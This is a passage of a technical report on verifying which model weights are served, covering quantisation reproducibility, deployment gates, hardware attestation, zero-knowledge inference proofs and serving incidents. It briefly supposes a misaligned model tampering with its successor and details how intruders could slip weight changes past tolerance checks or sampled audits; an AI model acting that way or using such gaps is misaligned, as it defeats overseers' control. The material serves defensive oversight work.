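A second party can check the record by converting the approved files again and comparing hashes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that the converter's signature cannot replace this check, because it shows only who issued the file.

Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories for GGUF, a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers. Of these, 198 contained a model file. None recorded the compiler, processor type or arithmetic settings used for the conversion, though 19 named the release of the conversion software.

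The missing details matter because processors can calculate $ab + c$ in two ways, either rounding the product before adding $c$ or rounding only once, at the end. The difference in the result is tiny, but it can change which step size the software chooses. When Liu and Tsai ran the same conversions on two types of processor with default settings, the files differed for three of the four formats they tried. A compiler setting that forces separate rounding made all four match, with no measurable effect on the quality of the one model they tested.

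They then tried to recreate eight published files from four repositories. They could not recreate any of the four 4-bit files from the published information alone. After they supplied the compiler setting and the precision the publisher had chosen for each table of weights, seven of the eight files matched exactly on one type of processor, and five on the other.

An auditor also needs the original calibration file. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same sample text, and none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. The entries typically differed by about 0.006 per cent, but using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tables of weights.

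A developer that controls its own conversion machines should find this easier than an outsider would. When Liu and Tsai ran the same program on the same machine, each of 16 configurations produced the same file in all ten runs. The developer can store the program, settings and calibration file with the record, then have a separate team repeat the conversion on a machine the first team can't alter.

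To save time, the second team could convert and check only a random sample of the model's blocks, but this reliably detects only widespread changes. If an intruder has altered 1 per cent of the blocks, checking 299 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one altered block. If the intruder has altered only one block in a model of a million, the team must check 950,000 for the same chance.

### When the hashes don't match

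Some conversions can't be reproduced exactly, perhaps because the developer no longer has the original machine. The auditor can then turn both copies back into ordinary numbers and check that they differ no more than legitimate conversions normally do.

This kind of tolerance is adequate for finding accidents, but an intruder could make small changes within it. Liu and Tsai estimated that someone could make scattered changes to up to about 0.2 per cent of the weights, or 3 million in the 1.5-billion-weight model they tested, without exceeding the differences between honest conversions. Their statistical test also missed a targeted edit to the table that represents words. If deliberate tampering is a concern, fixing the conversion process until the hashes match is better than widening the tolerance.

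The auditor should also compare the two copies' answers and repeat the comparison, because the same copy can answer differently after a restart. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, started one 4-bit model three times with identical settings and asked it the same 2,400 questions. Two of the runs differed on four answers, but each differed from the third on 22. A single repeat could therefore have understated the normal variation about fivefold. They recommend running both versions on the same serving software and restarting the quantised one more than once.

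### What quantisation does to capability

Most studies find that 8-bit models score about as well as the originals. *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* summarises more than 500,000 evaluations of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. One 8-bit format caused no measurable loss, and another a loss of 1 to 3 per cent. Models with 4-bit weights often did about as well as 8-bit models. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), the largest fall in accuracy among five quantised models was 3.1 percentage points.

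Results vary more between models and tasks at 4 bits than at 8 bits. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) tested five models on medical questions and found negligible losses at 8 bits but substantial losses for some models at 4 bits.

A model's score can also stay almost the same while many of its answers change. Blagojevich and Sunderland tested two models that choose an answer from a fixed list. Converting the larger model to one 4-bit format lowered its score by a net six questions out of 31,275, but changed 1,000 of its answers. Of these, 436 went from right to wrong, 430 went from wrong to right, and 134 went from one wrong answer to another.

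On a smaller set of 2,400 questions, changes that leave the weights alone, such as restarting the server or switching serving software, altered at most 0.92 per cent of answers. Quantising to 8 bits altered 0.88 to 2.12 per cent, and quantising to 4 bits altered 3.5 to 5.79 per cent. The test used two models from one family on one device, so other systems may give different figures.

Small tests can easily miss a loss of accuracy. In *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (2026), 4-bit quantisation changed older models' scores by 0.4 to 3.2 points, less than the variation between small samples of questions. Asking the original and quantised versions the same questions makes a loss much easier to detect. If quantisation makes 3 per cent of answers switch between right and wrong, about 2,400 shared questions give the developer an 80 per cent chance of detecting a net loss of one point. If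 each version answered a separate random set, the test would need more than 20,000 questions per version for a model with accuracy near 83 per cent.

### What quantisation does to safety

Google's 2024 paper states that quantisation doesn't lose enough precision to make a model predict wrongly. The changed answers show that this doesn't always hold, and studies of refusals give developers a stronger reason to test the converted model.

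Kadadekar (2026) examined 51 combinations of models and formats in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*. In ten of them, text quality held roughly steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 percentage points, so a developer that tested only quality could have approved all ten. Seven of the ten used AWQ or GPTQ, two common 4-bit quantisation methods, and none used the 8-bit format.

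Quantisation can also make a model refuse more often. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three small chat models with their 4-bit copies. Llama 3.2 3B complied with 45 per cent of a set of jailbreak prompts (designed to get round a model's safeguards), but its 4-bit copy complied with 34.8 per cent. The copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm.

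The 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply to a harmful request, an AI judge found that the original continued into harmful content 18 per cent of the time and the copy 24.2 per cent. The increase estimated from human labels was larger, at 19.4 points, but had a wide margin of error (6 to 33.4 points). Neither the third model's 4-bit copy nor the 8-bit copies of any of the three models changed significantly.

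Kaya also made copies with random errors as large as the real rounding errors. On average, these barely changed how often the two affected models complied. Another 4-bit format didn't significantly change either model. The effect therefore depends on the particular errors a conversion introduces, so a developer can't predict it from the number of bits.

Kadadekar found that two 4-bit versions of Llama 3.2 3B refused about 21 and 23 percentage points less often, whereas Kaya's version refused more often. The studies used different conversion methods and prompts, so both results could be right. Both used small models, with at most about 7 billion weights, and it is unclear how much conversion would change frontier models.

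Researchers have also shown that a converted model can misbehave where the original did not, so the converted version needs testing too. The simplest way is to run the main safety review on the version users will receive. A developer that serves several versions should at least repeat the tests of refusals and dangerous capabilities on each.

### Google's deployment gate

Records and tests are of little use if an engineer can put an unapproved model into service. A *deployment gate* is software that blocks a program from starting unless the program meets the rules for approval. Google runs one called Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB). Borg is the system that starts and manages programs on Google's machines.

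In an account last updated in May 2024, Google describes how the gate works:

1. Each service has a policy that states what code and settings may run under its name. Changing the policy requires a review.
2. An engineer asks Borg to start a program.
3. BAB checks the program against the policy. By default, a signed build record must connect the program to source code in Google's repository, which normally means that a second engineer has reviewed it. The program's settings must have gone through the same process.
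4. If the program passes, Borg gives it a certificate, which it needs to identify itself to other services. If it fails, Borg doesn't start it.

The check applies even if the engineer has permission to deploy programs. Services that don't handle sensitive data can have looser policies, and a service can occasionally opt out of blocking for a good reason.

BAB also checks running programs at least once a day and alerts their owners if any break the current policy. This audit finds programs that started under an older policy or bypassed the gate, but it doesn't stop them.

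According to *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025), Google first ran the gate in a "dry-run" mode, which reported violations without blocking anything. Staff found they were spending more time fixing problems than preventing them, so Google now usually turns on blocking from the start for new projects. Borg starts more than 4 billion containers (programs packaged with everything they need) each week, which suggests that such checks can work at a very large scale.

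When engineers need to repair a failed service before anyone can review the code, they can bypass Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB) by setting an emergency flag and giving a reason. BAB logs the reason and a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. Google's account doesn't mention a second approver. The record makes misuse easy to investigate, but only after the unreviewed program is running.

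An AI developer could narrow its emergency override. Engineers might need to run unreviewed serving code, but they should rarely need unreviewed weights, because they can go back to an earlier approved model. The override could still require an approved weight hash. It could also expire after a few hours unless two people renew it.

### Extending the gate to models

A gate that checks only programs can miss swapped weights that the serving program loads afterwards. The developer can prevent this by putting the hash of the release manifest in the settings that the gate checks, and having the serving program refuse any weights, prompt or adapter that the manifest doesn't list. To load anything else, an intruder would have to get a change to the program or its settings through review, or tamper with the machine after the check.

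Google's 2024 paper describes some of what such a gate needs. The company gives every version of a model a unique identifier and records its SHA-256 hash in a catalogue. Google suggests that software with complete records of how a model was made could automatically decide whether that model may be used in production. But training is harder to record than an ordinary software build, because it takes a long time and is difficult to isolate from other systems. Google was exploring whether it could reconstruct the missing details from logs of which files each training job had read.

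### Checking the model after loading

The gate checks a model when it starts, but someone who controls the machine could change the weights in memory later. The weights should stay constant while the model answers requests, so the developer can hash them again at intervals. The serving software may have rearranged the weights during loading, so the reference hash has to come from a trusted machine that arranges them the same way.

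Checking the weights regularly need not slow the service much. An hourly check of 140 GB of weights means reading about 39 MB per second if the software spreads the work evenly. The result is more reliable if it comes through the hardware-enforced channel that Banerjee and Aarne recommend, which could be based on hardware attestation.

Hashing the weights also reveals accidental memory faults in them, but not faults in the data the model produces as it runs. Servers store intermediate results for text they have already processed, and may share them between requests. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) reports that flipping a single bit in these results produced fluent but altered answers for 13 of the 16 bit positions. Monitoring for garbled or repetitive text would miss these errors, but a checksum on each stored block can detect the fault.

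Processors can also make mistakes in arithmetic. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers, and software can check a product $C = AB$ by adding up the rows. If $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, then

$$\mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T} C = (\mathbf{1}^{\mathsf T} A)\,B$$

The two sides should be equal, and calculating the right-hand side takes far less work than repeating the multiplication. With whole numbers, which some quantised models use, any difference indicates a fault. The check can miss two errors that cancel out. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) examines a more elaborate method designed to correct faults that ordinary checksums miss.

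**Inventories.** A popular model runs as many separate copies, called replicas, and the developer needs a list of all of them. For each replica, the list should give the machine, the manifest's identifier, the time of the last hash check and any override in force. During a staged rollout, the list can allow two manifests at once.

Checking a sample of replicas is not enough to catch a deliberate swap, since an intruder might alter only the one that serves a particular customer. If one replica in 400 is altered, checking 20 at random gives a 5 per cent chance of finding it. The developer should also compare its list of replicas with a separate source, such as the network's record of which machines receive requests, because an intruder could run a replica that never appears on the list.

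### Models used inside the company

Employees may use a model for months before the public can, and the model may have access to the developer's code. Banerjee and Aarne point out that many companies want their models to automate AI research, which would give a misaligned model many chances to tamper with its successor.

Google allows development and testing jobs to run with fewer controls if they can't reach sensitive data. AI developers could apply the same rule if they judge each job by what the model can reach rather than by whether it is "internal". Researchers may try dozens of checkpoints a day, and a recorded hash is probably enough for a checkpoint running in an isolated test. A coding agent that can edit training code or conversion scripts needs an approved manifest and a gate, just as a public model does.

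The agent also shouldn't be able to approve releases or change the gate's policy. Google's process normally requires approval from an engineer other than the author of a change. If one copy of a model writes a change and another copy approves it, a flaw they share could affect both the change and the approval, so a person should approve changes to the gate and to the conversion system.

Google's publications show that it has run a strict gate for ordinary software for years and was extending parts of it to models in 2024, but they don't show that the weights of every model it serves must now pass the gate. Google also says that human review before deployment doesn't suit repeated experiments with machine-learning code, and that it has "alternative controls" for these, which it doesn't describe. Anthropic's statement about two-party controls doesn't show what its servers check before they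 load a model.

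## Proving to outsiders which weights are running

A deployment gate controls what a developer's machines run, but customers and outside evaluators can't see whether the gate is on, so they need evidence that doesn't depend on the developer's word. A server's processor can supply some of it by signing a report of the software it loaded. The developer can also attach a mathematical proof to a model's answer, and anyone can check that proof against a value published for the approved weights.

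### How hardware attestation works

Hardware attestation uses a protected part of a machine, known as an enclave. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory and stops the machine's administrators from reading or changing it. Suppose a user wants to check a server that runs the hypothetical Heron 2:

1. As the enclave starts, the hardware hashes each piece of software it loads, including the kernel (the core of the operating system) and the serving program.
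2. The hardware combines these hashes into one value, the *measurement*.
3. The serving program creates a new pair of keys and gives the public key to the processor.
4. The processor signs the measurement and the public key, using a private key that nobody should be able to extract from the chip.
5. The user's software checks the signature, compares the measurement with the expected value, and encrypts the request with the enclave's public key.

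For each piece of software $s_i$, the hardware updates the measurement $m$ as follows:

$$m_i = h\big(m_{i-1} \,\|\, h(s_i)\big)$$

Changing, removing or reordering any piece changes the final value. A malicious program that loads late can add to the measurement but can't restore the value an uncompromised machine would have.

Signing the enclave's public key prevents the operator from showing the user a report from an honest server and sending the request to a different one. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) uses this key exchange in a system for verifiable safety tests. The user's software should also send a random number for the processor to include in the report, so that the operator can't reuse an old report.

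The user still needs to know what measurement to expect. If the developer publishes the serving software and makes its build reproducible, outsiders can compute the measurement themselves. Otherwise, they have to rely on an auditor who has inspected the software.

### Covering weights that load after boot

The serving program reads Heron 2's weights from disk after the enclave has started. By then the measurement is complete, so a server with substituted weights would produce the same report as one with the approved weights.

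Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models in enclaves, closes this gap with Modelwrap, an open-source tool that downloads a fixed version of a model and packs it into a read-only disk image. The tool then cuts the image into 4-kilobyte blocks and builds a hash tree over them. The operator puts the tree's root hash in the command that starts the kernel, and the hardware includes that command in the measurement.

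When the serving program reads a block of the model, a Linux component called dm-verity hashes the block and checks it against the root hash. If the check fails, the program gets a read error instead of the data. So if someone replaces Heron 2's weights on disk, the server can't load them. If they replace the root hash too, the server will load the new weights, but the measurement will change and the user's check will fail.

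Checking every read also protects against someone replacing the files between a signature check and loading. dm-verity is well established; Android phones have used it to protect their system files since 2013.

Modelwrap adds modest overhead, according to the company's own benchmarks. The hash tree increases the model's size by about 0.8 per cent, as expected from storing a 32-byte hash for every 4,096-byte block. Packing the 554 GB model Kimi K2 took 13 minutes 25 seconds, but the operator has to do this only once per version. Loading a model that isn't already cached in memory takes about 80 per cent longer. Once loaded, the model answers at full speed because it no longer reads from the disk.

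The root hash fixes the contents of one disk. A serving program could still download an adapter or a system prompt without changing the measurement, so whoever approves the measurement has to read the program and confirm that it uses only files the measurement covers. dm-verity also can't detect changes to weights already in memory, so the user depends on the enclave and the GPU to protect them.

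### Weights that stay private

Anyone can run Modelwrap on an openly available model and check the resulting root hash. Heron 2's developer would run Modelwrap on its private weights and publish only the hash. Users couldn't recompute the hash, but they could see whether it stayed the same. The developer could also encrypt the disk and release the key only to an enclave with the right measurement, which would keep the weights secret from the hosting company.

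Like log entries, the processor's reports show when the model changes, but an unchanging hash doesn't show that anyone reviewed the model. For users to check that, the release manifest has to include the root hash of the packed image, and the outside evaluator has to confirm that the image contains the approved files. Users can then compare the hash in the processor's report with the one the evaluator confirmed.

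Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles AI requests too demanding for a phone or laptop. Apple records the measurements of its server software in a public log, and researchers can download the software to inspect it. A user's device automatically checks servers against the log and encrypts its request only for those whose attested software appears there. But because Apple makes the device, the server chip and the software, the system protects users better against an intruder or a rogue employee than against Apple itself.

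Frontier developers have published research on enclaves too. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces tools for protecting the company's weights and its users' data. A developer could use such tools to keep weights secret without showing users which weights are running.

### Attaching test results to the same hash

If a safety test runs in an enclave, the outside evaluator no longer has to take the developer's word for which files were loaded. In the system that Schnabl and colleagues built, the developer sends encrypted weights into the enclave, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. The developer never sees the questions, so it can't train the model on them, and the auditor can't copy the weights. When the test finishes, the hardware signs a record

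$$\big(h(M),\; h(T),\; R\big)$$

where $M$ is the model, $T$ is the test code with its questions, and $R$ is the score. The signed record goes into a transparency log. An enclave that later serves the model downloads the record, hashes the weights that the developer loads, and stops if the hashes differ. With each answer, the user gets a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the test score.

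The prototype was slow because Amazon's enclaves ran it on ordinary processors without a GPU. It used a 4-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B and produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for an unprotected GPU running the 16-bit version. A test that generates a million tokens would take more than six days in the enclave and about 83 minutes on the GPU. The enclave cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens and the GPU $0.12, a ratio of about 48. (The paper's summary gives 21.7, but that figure compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside an enclave.)

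Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about fivefold. The overhead may be much lower. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) cites measurements of an NVIDIA H100 in which protection reduced throughput by 15.4 per cent when the GPU handled one request at a time and by 2.9 per cent with 64 at a time.

The design also lets a developer have a quantised copy audited and then serve the full model, using a signed record that the copy was made from that model. This is a weak point, because quantised models sometimes refuse harmful requests more or less often than the originals. A developer that relies on the audit score should serve the copy that was audited.

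### Proving an answer mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a statement is true without revealing the secret information behind it. For Heron 2, the statement would be that the committed weights produce a particular answer from a particular prompt. The user wouldn't have to trust any chip maker.

The checksum test for faulty processors, which adds up the rows of a product $C = AB$, contains part of the idea. It can miss errors that cancel out, and a dishonest developer could arrange for them to do so. A checker can prevent this by multiplying the rows by random numbers $\mathbf{r}$ before adding them:

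$$\mathbf{r}^{\mathsf T} C = (\mathbf{r}^{\mathsf T} A)\,B \pmod p$$

If any entry of $C$ is wrong, the two sides agree with probability at most $1/p$, or about one in two billion for a 31-bit prime $p$. The developer must commit to its results before it learns the random numbers, so the software derives these numbers from a hash of the commitments. Further steps let the checker verify the proof without needing the full tables $A$, $B$ and $C$, and random masks keep the proof from revealing the weights.

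Proofs of this kind recently became possible for much larger models. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) put the limit for existing systems at about 13 billion weights. That November, Anthropic and academic and industry collaborators released FlashProve, which they tested on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model. FlashProve processes about 110 tokens per second.

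The table's figures for the older zkLLM come from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), and those for FlashProve come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes the third system, built at the company MoonMath.ai.

| System | Model tested | Proving speed | Proof size | Time to check | Hides weights? |
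|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 388 seconds for one inference | 0.2 MB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 110 tokens per second | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 17–21 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | About 44 tokens per second | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens | 19 seconds | No |

Proving an answer still takes far more computing time than producing it. FlashProve used about 72 times as much GPU time as a standard serving program processing the same text, and 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. Proving with Sable took 41 to 50 times as long as running Sable's own version of the model. Solberg calculates that someone could reconstruct the weights from about 19,000 of Sable's proofs, so Sable currently suits models whose weights are already public.

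FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens, which rules out most tests of AI agents, whose transcripts are far longer. By default, a proof covers only the next token after a stretch of text. A developer can check every token of a reply, but that check is looser than requiring each token to be the model's top choice. The system also reveals the model's architecture. Help Net Security reports that the team proved the protocol's security properties in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics. The Lean proofs don't automatically cover the program that generates FlashProve's proofs or the faster of the two programs that check them.

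Proof systems such as FlashProve and Sable need exact whole-number arithmetic, but GPUs normally round as they calculate. The developer therefore has to make an integer version of the model, and the proof applies only to that version. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the top choice of FlashProve's integer model at every token.

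Small differences are enough to explain that result. On one set of texts, the integer and 16-bit models' top choices differed at 6.8 per cent of positions. If such differences occurred independently, fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies would match throughout.

A developer would have to serve the integer version of its model to prove which weights produced its everyday answers, and reviewers would have to test that version like any other converted model. Sable's integer version of Qwen2.5 was 8.3 per cent worse than the original on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text.

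Other researchers avoid the integer version by checking samples of the normal calculation and allowing for rounding. Song proposes such a system, but under its default settings a provider could pass with just under half of the computation wrong. Song's preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and its main tests used a model with only 0.6 billion weights. The sampling method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* produces proofs that take about 12 milliseconds to check, but each proof reveals some of the weights.

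### Using proofs in an evaluation

An evaluator could record the commitment to Heron 2's weights, then ask the developer to prove that those weights produced the replies in the test. Users could later ask for proof that the same weights produced the replies they received. The evaluator should choose which replies to check only after receiving them, so that the developer can't use the committed weights for those replies alone.

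Song suggests limiting the extra GPU time by proving only 1 per cent of replies. On FlashProve's figures, this would add about 72 per cent to the GPU time, whereas proving every reply would multiply it by 72. If a substitute model wrote 500 replies, a random 1 per cent check would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If it wrote five, the chance would be about 5 per cent. A user who fears being singled out would therefore do better to ask for proofs of their own replies.

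Even then, the user would get the proof after the reply. Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) points out that a tampered answer could reach someone before a check exposed it. An attested server lets the user check before sending the prompt.

No frontier developer is known to offer such proofs to customers. Ticong notes that Anthropic describes FlashProve as an unmaintained research artifact and has announced no plan to add it to Claude. The start-up Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second with a different model but has not published its code, according to Infobae. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* describes Attestable's figures as early results, with a limit of 16,000 tokens.

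### Attestation among other ways of checking

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider how rival states could check each other's use of thousands of AI chips. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle detect a violation on its own:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
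- sensors that measure, for example, a data centre's power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work.

Hardware attestation is part of the layer built into the chips. Baker and colleagues think this layer could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. They expect that a determined state could get round both this layer and the external devices until researchers solve many open problems. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need less preparation, but their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

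The report also distinguishes checking declared computing from finding hidden computing. The distinction matters for a single company too, because reports from attested servers don't show whether the company runs unlisted ones, and zero-knowledge proofs cover only the replies that someone asks the developer to prove. An employee or a power meter could reveal the unlisted servers.

### Where protected hardware can fail

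A user who accepts an attestation report trusts the chip maker, because anyone who controls the maker's signing keys could certify an unprotected machine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this a serious obstacle to international agreements, because only a few companies make such chips. They estimate that chips designed for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that each party can choose which to trust. But a flaw in any one maker's hardware could leak the weights or the test questions.

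Researchers have repeatedly found weaknesses in enclaves. Some let attackers infer secrets from side effects such as timing, and others let them interfere with the enclave or its memory. Leaking the weights would harm the developer but wouldn't make a false report pass. It would be worse for users if someone stole the processor's signing key, because the thief could sign reports for any machine. Since the measurement covers the firmware, users can refuse machines with known flaws, but not those with unpublished ones.

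**Physical access** is a particular problem when a developer runs its own servers. Companies usually use enclaves to protect their data from the cloud provider that owns the machines. Here the developer being checked owns the machines, and it can tamper with them in private for months. Putting the servers in an independent company's building would help. Sealed enclosures that reveal tampering would also help, but Baker and colleagues list suitable enclosure designs among the problems that still need work.

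Large models are harder to verify because they run on many processors. A 2 TB model needs at least 25 processors with 80 GB of memory each. The user needs evidence about every processor and the connections between them, because one unprotected processor could alter the results it passes on. In mid-2025, Schnabl and colleagues wrote that protected GPUs could not yet work together in this way. Tinfoil has since packaged the 554 GB Kimi K2 for use in enclaves, which suggests that the limit has eased, although its benchmarks cover only packing and loading. Song writes that GPU attestation doesn't extend to other AI chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium.

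The user's software also has to check every replica that might receive a request before sending that replica anything. Few people will do this by hand, and if they use the developer's own app, they are trusting the developer to make it really perform the check. An independent app with public source code would avoid that problem, if the developer lets customers connect with it.

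## Why an unchanged model can behave differently in service

A server can load the approved weights and still give answers unlike those the reviewers saw. Someone who notices that the hypothetical Heron 2 behaves differently therefore has to consider several innocent causes that leave the weight files unchanged before suspecting a swap.

| Cause | What it changes | Would the release manifest reveal it? |
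|---|---|---|
| Order of arithmetic, which depends on other users' requests | The last digits of the model's calculations | No |
| Hardware or compiler | How the machine rounds, sorts or combines numbers | Only if the manifest lists both |
| Routing | Which server or model answers | Only if it covers the routing rules |
| Chat template or system prompt | The text the model receives | Usually |
| Sampling settings | How the software picks each token | Yes, unless a customer's request overrides them |
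| Filters | Whether the service blocks or redirects a request | Yes |

### Rounding and batch size

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4:

$$(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000 \qquad\qquad 1000 + (4 + 4) = 1010$$

On the left, 1,004 rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again after rounding. On the right, the two 4s add up to 8 first, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

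A language model scores each possible next token by computing sums with thousands of terms. At temperature zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score. Suppose "Queens" scores 18.250 and "New" scores 18.125. These are neighbouring values in bf16, a common 16-bit format whose values are 0.125 apart between 16 and 32. Adding the terms in another order could reverse the two scores, and the software would then pick "New". The model computes each later token from all the text so far, so the rest of the answer may change too.

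*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, measured how often an unchanged model gives different answers to the same prompt. Researchers at the lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an openly available model, with the temperature set to zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

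All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so answers can differ in wording without differing in quality. Two full answers picked at random would match less than 8 per cent of the time, so an auditor who treated every difference as evidence of a swapped model would raise a false alarm in more than nine out of ten comparisons.

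Researchers found that the unpredictable order in which processor cores finish their work is not the main reason an unchanged model's outputs differ, though engineers often blame it. When the researchers repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, they got the same result every time.

An unchanged model's output can vary with batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. In a large batch, each processor core can add up all the terms for one request. A small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between several cores and then combines the partial results. The order of addition therefore depends on how busy the service is, which a user can't see or control.

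The lab's fix makes the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For example, the software splits the sum for a long conversation into pieces of a fixed length instead of a fixed number of pieces. With this fix, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The fix made the model slower. On one GPU running a smaller model, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 seconds with the first version of the fix. An improved version took 42 seconds, about 62 per cent longer than normal, though the researchers had made little effort to optimise it. They built their demonstration on vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program. vLLM and its rival SGLang have since added optional modes that work this way. Even in these modes, a different GPU or software version can produce different results.

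### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Rounding usually causes harmless variation, but faults in the serving stack can make a model noticeably worse. In August 2025, users began complaining about the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the problem to three faults that overlapped in time. Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium chips, and the faults affected different models and platforms.

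From 5 August, the router sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for conversations of up to a million tokens. These servers gave worse answers to ordinary requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work between servers increased the number of misrouted requests. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. About 30 per cent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misrouted during this period. The router tended to send a user's later messages to the same server, so some people got many bad answers while others saw no problem.

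The second fault began on 25 August, when Anthropic misconfigured its TPU servers. The software occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense. Some users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The third fault can be traced to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token. The model computed probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits. Two parts of the program could then get different results for which token was the most probable, and that token would be dropped. Engineers added a workaround.

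In late August 2025, engineers rewrote the code to remove the disagreement and took out the workaround, which had been hiding another fault. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and for certain batch sizes and model configurations it sometimes returned completely wrong results. The fault could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before it or whether an engineer had turned on debugging tools.

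Anthropic confirmed the compiler fault in Claude Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change for that model on 4 September. Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident log, listed two faults as resolved on 9 September. Three days later, Anthropic added that one of them also affected Opus 3.

Anthropic had run benchmarks and safety evaluations, and had tried changes on small groups of users first. These checks missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so its final answer may still be right. The evaluations were also too noisy to detect small drops reliably. If misrouting lowered a test score by 20 points on the affected requests, misrouting 0.8 per cent of requests would lower the overall score by only 0.16 points, while misrouting 16 per cent would lower it by 3.2.

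Privacy rules also hindered the investigation by limiting which conversations engineers could read. The three faults produced different symptoms, so the complaints seemed random. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, staff didn't immediately connect them to the routing change made that day.

Anthropic switched to an exact but slightly less efficient method for finding the most probable tokens. It added a test for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish working from broken software. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the production systems, where they could catch errors such as the misrouting.

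If Anthropic's account is right, checking the hashes of the weights would not have revealed any of these faults. A manifest covering the inference code and routing rules would have changed each time, but Anthropic's staff made the changes deliberately and would presumably have approved the new manifests. A dated list of manifests could still have helped the investigators, who had no clear way to connect complaints to recent changes.

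### Further incidents in 2026

In spring 2026, users again complained that Claude Code had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes in the software around the model and states that the API and the inference software were unaffected.

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long delays had made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
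- On 26 March, it introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software cleared the reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude lost track of why it had made earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a length limit to the system prompt, including 100 words for most final answers. Several weeks of internal tests had found no problem, but a broader set later included one evaluation on which scores fell by 3 per cent. Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

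Internal use of Claude Code didn't expose the problems at first, partly because staff were using different builds from the public (InfoQ, 2026). A user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had begun editing code sooner, after less research. Anthropic hasn't confirmed everything in her analysis, but InfoQ considers the symptoms she reported consistent with Anthropic's account.

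A provider may also deliberately route requests to a different model. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, it used monitors to detect signs of suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* warns that the monitors may occasionally flag legitimate work. An evaluator testing GPT-5.3-Codex's hacking skills could therefore end up measuring GPT-5.2. The evaluator can check the request logs to see which model responded.

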